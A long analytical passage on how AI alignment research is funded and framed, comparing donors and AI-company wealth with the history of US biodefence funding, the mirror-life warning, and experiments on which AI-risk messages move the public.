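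> *To Thinking Machines Lab:* Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and retraining may break the tools that keep it honest. We will test our detector on hundreds of retrained versions and publish it for anyone to use.

The same team could honestly send all three pitches and reuse most of its code, but it would be promising a different experiment in each. If only Thinking Machines Lab accepts, the team will learn whether its detector still works after retraining, but very little about models more capable than today's. A call for proposals can therefore cause research to drift by funding one test rather than another, even if the researchers' motives never change.

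The British funding call also used blunter language than ministers did when promoting it, and included a question about AI systems that might try to do harm. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025, by contrast, it presented alignment as a way to overcome a lack of trust, which it called "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". By February 2026, OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the aim as making AI systems work as they're supposed to.

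One donor may fund AI work under several headings. Coefficient Giving has asked for proposals that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI" (*Request for Proposals*, summary). It also offered $10–30 million for work on AI and health in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the $150,000 grant for 2026 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Measuring funding for existential risk by counting words in grant titles would miss that grant.

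### Existential money under a near-term title

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, offering $20 million over two years. The call for proposals covered AI in high-stakes settings, extreme events and unexpected behaviour, but not extinction. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the programme. That year a recruiter for Open Philanthropy's technical safety team wrote in *New roles on my team* that the team was looking for research that would help to "understand and reduce AI x-risk" (existential risk).

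Dan Hendrycks, who announced the programme to AI safety readers, said it had taken a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. The call's technical conditions protected some of what the donor wanted, though researchers could meet them without any interest in extinction risk. The call invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, a description that could fit the deception detector. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving general performance, the problem that Ren and colleagues later found in many safety tests.

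Applicants still interpreted the title broadly. The first awards, worth $10.9 million in total, included an MIT project to keep power systems safe when AI meets unfamiliar conditions. A Harvard project on generative AI covered both near-term and long-term safety. The MIT project is probably less useful to someone who fears that a model will conceal its aims.

The near-term wording may explain why a government agency added public money and why university engineers applied. It can't explain why Open Philanthropy contributed, since its staff were already worried about existential risk. The NSF named Open Philanthropy as its partner, so applicants could find out what motivated the donor.

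### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 is 25 to 50 times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, so smaller donors focused on existential risk could not replace Moskovitz and Tuna if they withdrew their funding. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world direct AI safety grants.

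Much of the money also depends on the success of the companies whose AI alignment researchers are trying to make safe. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives its value as $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. About half its employees take part in donation matching, which added three dollars to every dollar early employees gave, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

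Before the flotation, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. His prediction covers giving to all causes, and nobody has promised any particular share to alignment.

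Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The shares would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts as its main example of what the fund could support. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house because it also has commercial value. Independent alignment researchers may therefore gain more from the founders' and employees' personal giving than from the fund.

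Austin Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if AI companies lost most of their value. He wrote his questions in October for a strategy summit and collected comments from about five people. He first asked how likely the leading companies were to fall drastically in value, perhaps by 80%, within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said they would have guessed higher.

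An invented donor shows what such a fall could do. Suppose someone has $10 billion, keeps 60% of it in AI companies and gives away 5% of the total each year. After an 80% fall in those companies, the donor has:

$10 billion × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = $5.2 billion

Annual giving would fall from $500 million to $260 million, even if the rest of the fortune held its value. Organisations that grew on the larger budget would have to lay off staff. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a recommended $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving.

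Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That would be true if the companies failed because their technology stopped improving. But Chen noted that a crash could also happen because a government shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. In that case, the donors would lose their money but AI would still be dangerous.

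A crash could also make the existential framing less convincing, since people who had just watched AI companies collapse might find an AI takeover harder to imagine. But faulty chatbots would still be in use, so older foundations in Humanity AI, such as Ford and MacArthur, would still have a reason to fund work on them. Those foundations didn't make their fortunes from AI.

The money also raises doubts about who can scrutinise AI companies independently. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research, among other groups, to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations.

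Connor Williams (2026) makes the broader charge, in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead. People do move between the funders and the companies. Joe Carlsmith, whose talk on existential risk did badly in Vael Gates and Collin Burns's study, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

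Moskovitz's conduct answers part of this charge. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that he and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. On the day of the IPO, the newspaper published his statement that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing." A donor who cared mainly about the share price would be unlikely to choose that day to say so. But the transfer only removed a personal conflict of interest. How much the nonprofit can spend from the stake still depends on Anthropic's value, and the couple's spokesman declined to name the organisation.

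Political opponents can also easily attack these connections. In *Misanthropic Altruism*, an article in Compact, William Thibeau urges Congress to demand disclosure of the grantmaking networks that fund AI laboratories. Researchers who take money from effective altruists may have to defend the movement's other beliefs, even if they don't share them.

### Whether the framing raised the money

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on AI's present harms, sees alignment funding as evidence that fear of superintelligence determines where resources go. It cites Open Philanthropy's $336 million and OpenAI's grants for research on "superhuman AI systems".

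The existential argument helped persuade some early donors. Tallinn has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing convinced him of the danger, which suggests that persuading one person can bring in tens of millions of dollars a year. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later, he donated to the Future of Life Institute. The existential argument probably motivated him to give, and the institute's mild open letter gave him something specific to fund.

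Open Philanthropy spent years examining the argument about AI risk. When Carlsmith joined full-time in 2019, it was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. He recalls the hypotheses about AI being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A funder that pays its own staff to examine a case this thoroughly is likely to care more about the evidence than about how an application is worded.

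Framing explains the recent growth even less well. Coefficient Giving already treated advanced AI as a potential catastrophe in 2016, but its commitments increased about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The head of its AI grantmaking attributes the new urgency partly to rapid progress, which led many experts to expect transformative AI sooner. The funder is also preparing the field for a possible wave of new donations. Its $352 million month came before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

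Wording may matter more to institutions such as the NSF and the Packard Foundation, whose officials have to fit a grant into an existing programme. An experiment is unlikely to settle this, because comparing two messages reliably takes thousands of people, and Hazell puts the number of grantmakers at 30 to 60.

Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth, and its head of AI grantmaking sees more promising projects than people to work on them. A more persuasive appeal to the same donors would therefore add little research. An appeal that won over a foundation with no stake in AI companies could do more, because the foundation could keep researchers employed if those companies lost their value.

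## How biosecurity used the money that fear of attack raised

Alignment research has attracted large sums for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether money raised by fear of catastrophe lasts, or whether recipients keep spending it on the danger people feared. Biodefence, the effort to protect people against deliberately released diseases, has a much longer record.

### Before and after the anthrax letters

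American officials worried about biological attack well before 2001. President Clinton became more interested in the threat after reading *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel about an engineered virus released in New York. According to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, about 120 large US cities had received tens of millions of dollars a year since the mid-1990s for training and equipment against chemical or biological weapons. These sums were modest, and most people thought the danger was hypothetical.

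In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials began to treat a larger attack as imminent. In December 2002 the Bush administration announced plans to vaccinate about 10 million health workers, emergency staff and soldiers against smallpox, which no longer existed in nature.

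Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | All other NIAID research |
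|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 |

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments that nobody would need unless an attack came. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 made the government a guaranteed customer, and *Anthrax revisited* gives the budget as $5.6 billion over a decade. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the programme had added 11 new products to the national stockpile, and that the US had spent about $79 billion in total on civilian biodefence since 2001.

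This money outlasted the sense of emergency. In February 2005 intelligence officials told Congress that terrorists would "inevitably" acquire biological weapons "over time", which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, took as a retreat from earlier warnings. NIAID's biodefence budget no longer grew quickly, but it did not fall. State and local laboratories also bought equipment and hired staff after 2001, but *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes only a "brief surge" in their spending. BioShield had a ten-year budget and NIAID had a permanent research programme, which may explain why their money lasted longer.

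Most of the BioShield money also went to the threat Congress feared, because the law limited what officials could buy with it. It is harder to say whether the whole effort made an attack less likely. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, although some scientists doubt the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the kind of programme the new money expanded. NIAID was by then paying for two national high-security laboratories and more than a dozen regional ones, which gave many more people access to dangerous microbes.

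### The microbiologists' revolt

In early 2005, 758 scientists signed an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that all had received NIH grants or reviewed applications in bacteriology and mycology. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, estimated that the signatories made up more than half the researchers working on bacterial and fungal diseases. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who organised the letter, called it a "no-confidence vote". Another 77 scientists employed by NIH sent a similar letter, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both, according to The Scientist.

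In *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (2005), Altman, Bassler and colleagues argued that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and researchers away from the study of ordinary microbes. They compared the number of grants awarded in 1996–2000 with the number from 2001 to January 2005. Because the second period was shorter, the last column of this table compares yearly averages.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
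|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes, used to study how microbes work in general | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

NIAID objected to the unequal periods, but correcting for them removes less than half of each decline. Its stronger objection was that the signatories had counted grants from only four review panels. NIAID said 21 panels were reviewing applications on bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 in 2004. When it counted the awards from all of them, the total rose sharply once biodefence money arrived. But that total could include work on anthrax, so it doesn't show whether research on harmless model bacteria grew or shrank.

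NIAID's main defence was that the money was additional, because the administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research and would have given it to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security if NIH had not received it. NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005. The number of non-biodefence research grants peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID blamed on rising costs in a flat budget. Success rates for applicants were similar in 2004, at 25.9% for biodefence and 23.5% for other work.

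Biodefence probably didn't take much money from NIAID's other research as a whole, but the government's budget office had already made the institute divert $233 million from existing programmes to anthrax vaccine, which infuriated AIDS researchers. The signatories could also have been right about their own area of microbiology, because NIAID's "other research" ranged from malaria to immunology.

The episode shows that researchers can be drawn into a field by money even if they don't share the fear that raised it. NIAID expected to support 887 biodefence research grants in 2005, up from 82 in 2000, although many microbiologists thought officials had greatly exaggerated the threat. It also shows how researchers can come to resent a focus on a catastrophe that they didn't choose as their priority. Researchers who study AI's present harms make a similar complaint about funding for work on superintelligence.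 More money for everyone might not satisfy them if they still thought the priorities were wrong.

### The dual-benefit argument

NIAID also told its critics that the vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance a country needs after an attack help in natural outbreaks too, an argument supporters of biodefence have used ever since. A drug that works against one dangerous bacterium may work against related bacteria in hospitals, and a laboratory that can identify anthrax overnight can also identify food poisoning.

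The institute had defined biodefence broadly enough to make this true. Its list of priority organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, the SARS virus and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Three of the diseases that the signatories had listed as important to public health (tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis) received some biodefence money. NIAID reported that between 2000 and 2004 its funding for outside research rose 105% for tuberculosis and 560% for *Shigella*. It attributed some of the growth to a doubling of NIH's whole budget. It gave no dollar amounts for these increases, so the largest percentage rises may have been in very small programmes.

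In 2006 Congress wrote the argument into law in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which covered emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural". The act led to a new agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), to develop treatments for such emergencies. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA awarded $959 million for antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, American clinics could use a vaccine that the government had helped develop in case of a smallpox attack.

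The broader purpose helped to keep the support of politicians in both parties, since a senator who thought bioterrorism unlikely could still vote for better hospitals. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years of bipartisan support, under Presidents Bush and Obama, for programmes that dealt with attacks, accidents and epidemics together.

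The drawback was that officials spent part of the money raised to prevent a catastrophe on everyday disease, so "biodefence" no longer meant only defence against attack. Someone who feared smallpox most would have preferred to spend the $959 million on smallpox. Alignment advocates who use a near-term framing hope to do the reverse, by raising money to fix everyday faults and spending part of it on preventing a catastrophe. NIAID could tell Congress openly that a tuberculosis grant was a bonus, but a company that pays for a deception detector to protect patients may be less pleased to hear that the team has spent a year testing it on simulated AI takeovers.

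### Panic and neglect after COVID-19

Public health specialists complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. Biodefence after 2001 only partly fits this description, but pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 fits it well.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and surveillance for future pandemics. The following spring it asked for about $88 billion over five years. Congress provided neither sum, although COVID-19 had by then killed about a million Americans. In September 2023 Congress let parts of the preparedness act lapse. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Companies had designed COVID-19 vaccines of this kind within days of learning the virus's genetic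 sequence.

Fear of another pandemic has since produced restrictions on research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for work whose risks officials consider greater than its benefits. Its main target is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make a microbe more harmful or infectious. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that specialists fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. People who fear a pandemic can still disagree about whether a particular experiment would prevent or cause one.

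The anthrax letters killed five people and led to years of preventive spending, but Congress did not fund the prevention plan even after COVID-19 had killed a million. This contrast gives advocates little basis for concluding that fear of a future attack moves governments more than harm they have already seen, because the two cases differed in many other ways. The anthrax letters arrived just after 11 September, when the country was united against an enemy. By 2022 Congress had spent trillions of dollars on pandemic relief, and the parties were fighting over vaccines and lockdowns. The comparison does count against the idea that a visible disaster will automatically produce money for preventing the next one, which some people expect of a serious AI accident.

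### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 a group of biologists asked their colleagues never to build mirror bacteria, which some of the group had been trying to build. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

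*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) explained why mirror bacteria could be disastrous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up for immune cells to inspect, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy body clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply until they killed their host.

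Mirror bacteria could also do well outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. They would struggle to use many natural foods, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could add the ability to consume ordinary sugar. The group could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans."

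They also didn't think safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might undo this, and a malicious person could remove the dependence. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

The 38 authors worked in nine countries. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of the authors in Think Global Health. They wrote that most of the group had begun as sceptics. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, recall that they started work on a mirror cell around 2018, hoping to make drugs that the body would not break down. They gave it up after learning of the danger.

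### How other specialists responded

Ting Zhu (2025), a leading researcher on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, did not sign. He argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, and is still years from finishing. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

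Zhu agreed that scientists should not create dangerous organisms, but thought it premature to restrict research now. He proposed waiting until someone builds an ordinary cell from its parts, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build and governments would still have time to act. He also questioned whether mirror bacteria would cause a catastrophe. Bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do.

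Zhu's own research gave him more to lose than most of the signatories had. A mirror ribosome could speed up drug discovery, but some scientists consider it a red line, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Zhu may be right about the science, but his case suggests that agreement becomes harder once a warning threatens somebody's current project.

Other critics disliked how insiders raised the alarm. The Spanish microbiologist Víctor de Lorenzo described a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox" in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, in which scientists start a fire, warn about it and then offer to put it out, drawing attention to their field. His example was Jon Beckwith, who announced the first isolation of a gene in 1969 and warned of the dangers at the same press conference. (Beckwith also signed the 2005 letter against biodefence priorities.)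 Critics make a similar charge against the heads of AI companies.

Experts still disagreed about the threat of mirror life in June 2026, when Cara (2026) asked several of them about it for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. One was "terrified" that a mirror organism might escape. Another took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making such an organism.

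International bodies have largely sided with those worried about mirror life. The World Health Organization (WHO) accepted in February 2026 that it "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm", and saw few benefits that chemists could not achieve by other means. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers reached a similar view, warning that continued progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" to build a mirror organism (quoted in Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026)). The signatories' organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, and the academies published the proceedings in 2026 (National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026)).

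Governments have done much less. In July, the RAND paper *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out policy responses or ways to explain the danger. In November, RAND was still publishing an introduction for officials who might never have heard of mirror life, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). According to the guide, scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

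### Why so many biologists accepted a catastrophic warning

Chemists rejected Eric Drexler's warning about runaway assemblers, and cryobiologists used boundary work to keep cryonicists out of their field. Biologists received the mirror-life warning much better, although it was at least as frightening as Drexler's and the organism was just as hypothetical as his assemblers.

The warning was persuasive partly because it came from people whose expertise was hard to dismiss. Adamala and Glass also gave up research they had been looking forward to, which made them more believable than someone who warns of a danger but keeps working on it. Many of the AI insiders who warn of extinction still build the technology because they fear leaving it to less careful rivals. Biologists could abandon mirror cells without that worry because hardly anyone else was trying to make them.

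The group also published a 299-page technical report with the article and asked for evidence that would prove them wrong. Readers who doubted the conclusion could look up the step they disagreed with, as Zhu did with the sugars. The group could break the danger into questions about digestion, immunity and nutrients that biologists already knew how to study. The argument about AI takeover is harder to break down this way. But AI researchers can at least experiment on today's models, while biologists have no mirror bacterium to examine and good reason not to make one.

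The remedy also disrupted unusually little existing work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identified two US grants for building mirror cells, both from 2019 and together worth nearly $4 million. The signatories wanted to ban mirror organisms and a few closely related components, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new limits on mirror-molecule drugs or most research on synthetic cells. Almost nobody had to change jobs, because by 2026 no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism.

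None of this proves that most biologists agree. People who examined the argument and weren't convinced would not have signed, and nobody has surveyed the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers think a moratorium would be unwise before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous.

Advocates of alignment research could be as technically detailed as the biologists and as careful to limit what they ask for. Those who want to halt frontier AI would find it harder to keep disruption as low, because a halt would stop the work of thousands of researchers.

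## What moves the public in experiments on AI messages

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI need support from voters, many of whom already worry about the technology. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can evidently expect disaster from a technology and still like using it, so several groups have tested which messages would lead them to do something about AI.

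### Polls before and after September 2026

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. That figure is higher than YouGov's 53%, but it may not show a rise, because a person can fear an outcome without thinking it likely. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. MIRI's call for a worldwide halt therefore goes further than most of them wanted.

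Other recent polls show concern about more familiar harms. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults, who think it will take jobs. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) describes growing worry about the environment, including the effects of data centres on electricity prices and water supplies. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that a Chapman University survey in October found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism.

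How people rank these worries depends on the question. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 concerns among Americans and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. But in an older survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, people picked their top three AI priorities for the government, and they most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Preventing extinction also ranked above reducing job losses. People may expect a government to deal with dangers they can do nothing about themselves, even if other problems bother them more day to day. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

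That warning applies to the claim, sometimes made in support of near-term messages, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Advocates have no good reason to believe that this concern has halved. People who repeat the claim credit the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, but the fieldwork all took place in June 2025. A two-year fall could only come from comparing this survey with an earlier poll, which may have used another question. In November 2025, the foundation's own staff wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that concern about losing control was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing the foundation's survey. YouGov's 63% from the month before is close to that.

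Politicians may care more about how important voters consider the issue. In the Seismic survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) similarly complained this November that large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

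In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Many critics of the existential framing made the same argument that year. They reasoned that attention is limited, so the time the public and legislators spend on a future AI takeover leaves less for biased hiring software.

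Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes ordinary people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a few opening lines. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

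Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
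|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

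The −0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect on readers is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

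The critics were often more worried about institutions than about readers. A survey respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but an agency with few staff has to choose which to work on. The evidence on institutions is mixed. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have cut off money for work on present harms, but it may well have taken up places on official agendas.

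### Which themes win a forced choice

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make people act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

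In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as the best and loses one each time someone picks it as the worst. If people see a message 1,000 times, call it the best 300 times and the worst 200 times, its score is:

(300 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.1

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last.

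This order doesn't match the division between near-term and existential framings very well. Messages about inequality, a present harm, did badly, while messages about weapons that could kill millions did better. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so better-written ones might likewise have moved the existential theme up.

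The scores are also only relative. Each question makes people pick one best and one worst message, so the scores average zero whether all 18 messages would move people or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, and they didn't record whether anyone later signed or wrote anything. Their result shows which message people prefer, but not how many more people any message would bring to a campaign.

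The paper offers three explanations for the low score of existential risk: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. It acknowledges that nobody has shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI. The third explanation doesn't fit well with Travis M.'s survey, in which 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

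Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants a public movement on AI. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but the strategy they propose depends on that result. They hope that anger about jobs and chatbots' effects on children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that such a campaign could stall after winning something much smaller, such as age limits for chatbots.

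### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about a harm from AI, then reported how willing they were to act. The lab converted the results into an index on which environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

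An index like this shows the order of the messages but not the size of the differences. If it measures how much each message increases the share of people willing to act, scores of 100 and 14 could mean that the environmental message added 30 percentage points and the extinction message 4.2, or that they added 2 points and 0.28. A campaign that switched from extinction to the environment would gain 258 more supporters for every 1,000 people it reached in the first case, but only about 17 in the second, where it might do better to look for a larger audience.

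Chance could also have affected several of the scores. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects, the lab planned to compare eight versions of its message. If the final trial split its participants evenly among eight versions, each group had about 430 people. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. With groups of that size and a signing rate near 25%, two messages would have to differ by about eight percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial could probably distinguish the highest-ranked themes from the lowest if the true gaps were large, but it probably couldn't distinguish neighbouring themes.

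The lab registered its plans in advance, which made it harder to select a flattering result later. According to the proposal, the research aimed to help campaigners mobilise people. The lab's director argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that separate protests over particular AI harms had yet to join into a larger movement, as happened with climate change. Its founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. None of this gives the lab a stake in extinction scoring badly, but an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone bases a campaign on the high score for environmental harms.

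### Why worry and action rank messages differently

Messages about job losses ranked first when Americans chose among messages, but well behind messages about environmental harms when Britons said how willing they were to act. The results don't contradict each other, because the countries and methods differed. A message can also do well at one stage between worry and action and badly at the next, as these invented figures for 1,000 readers of each message illustrate.

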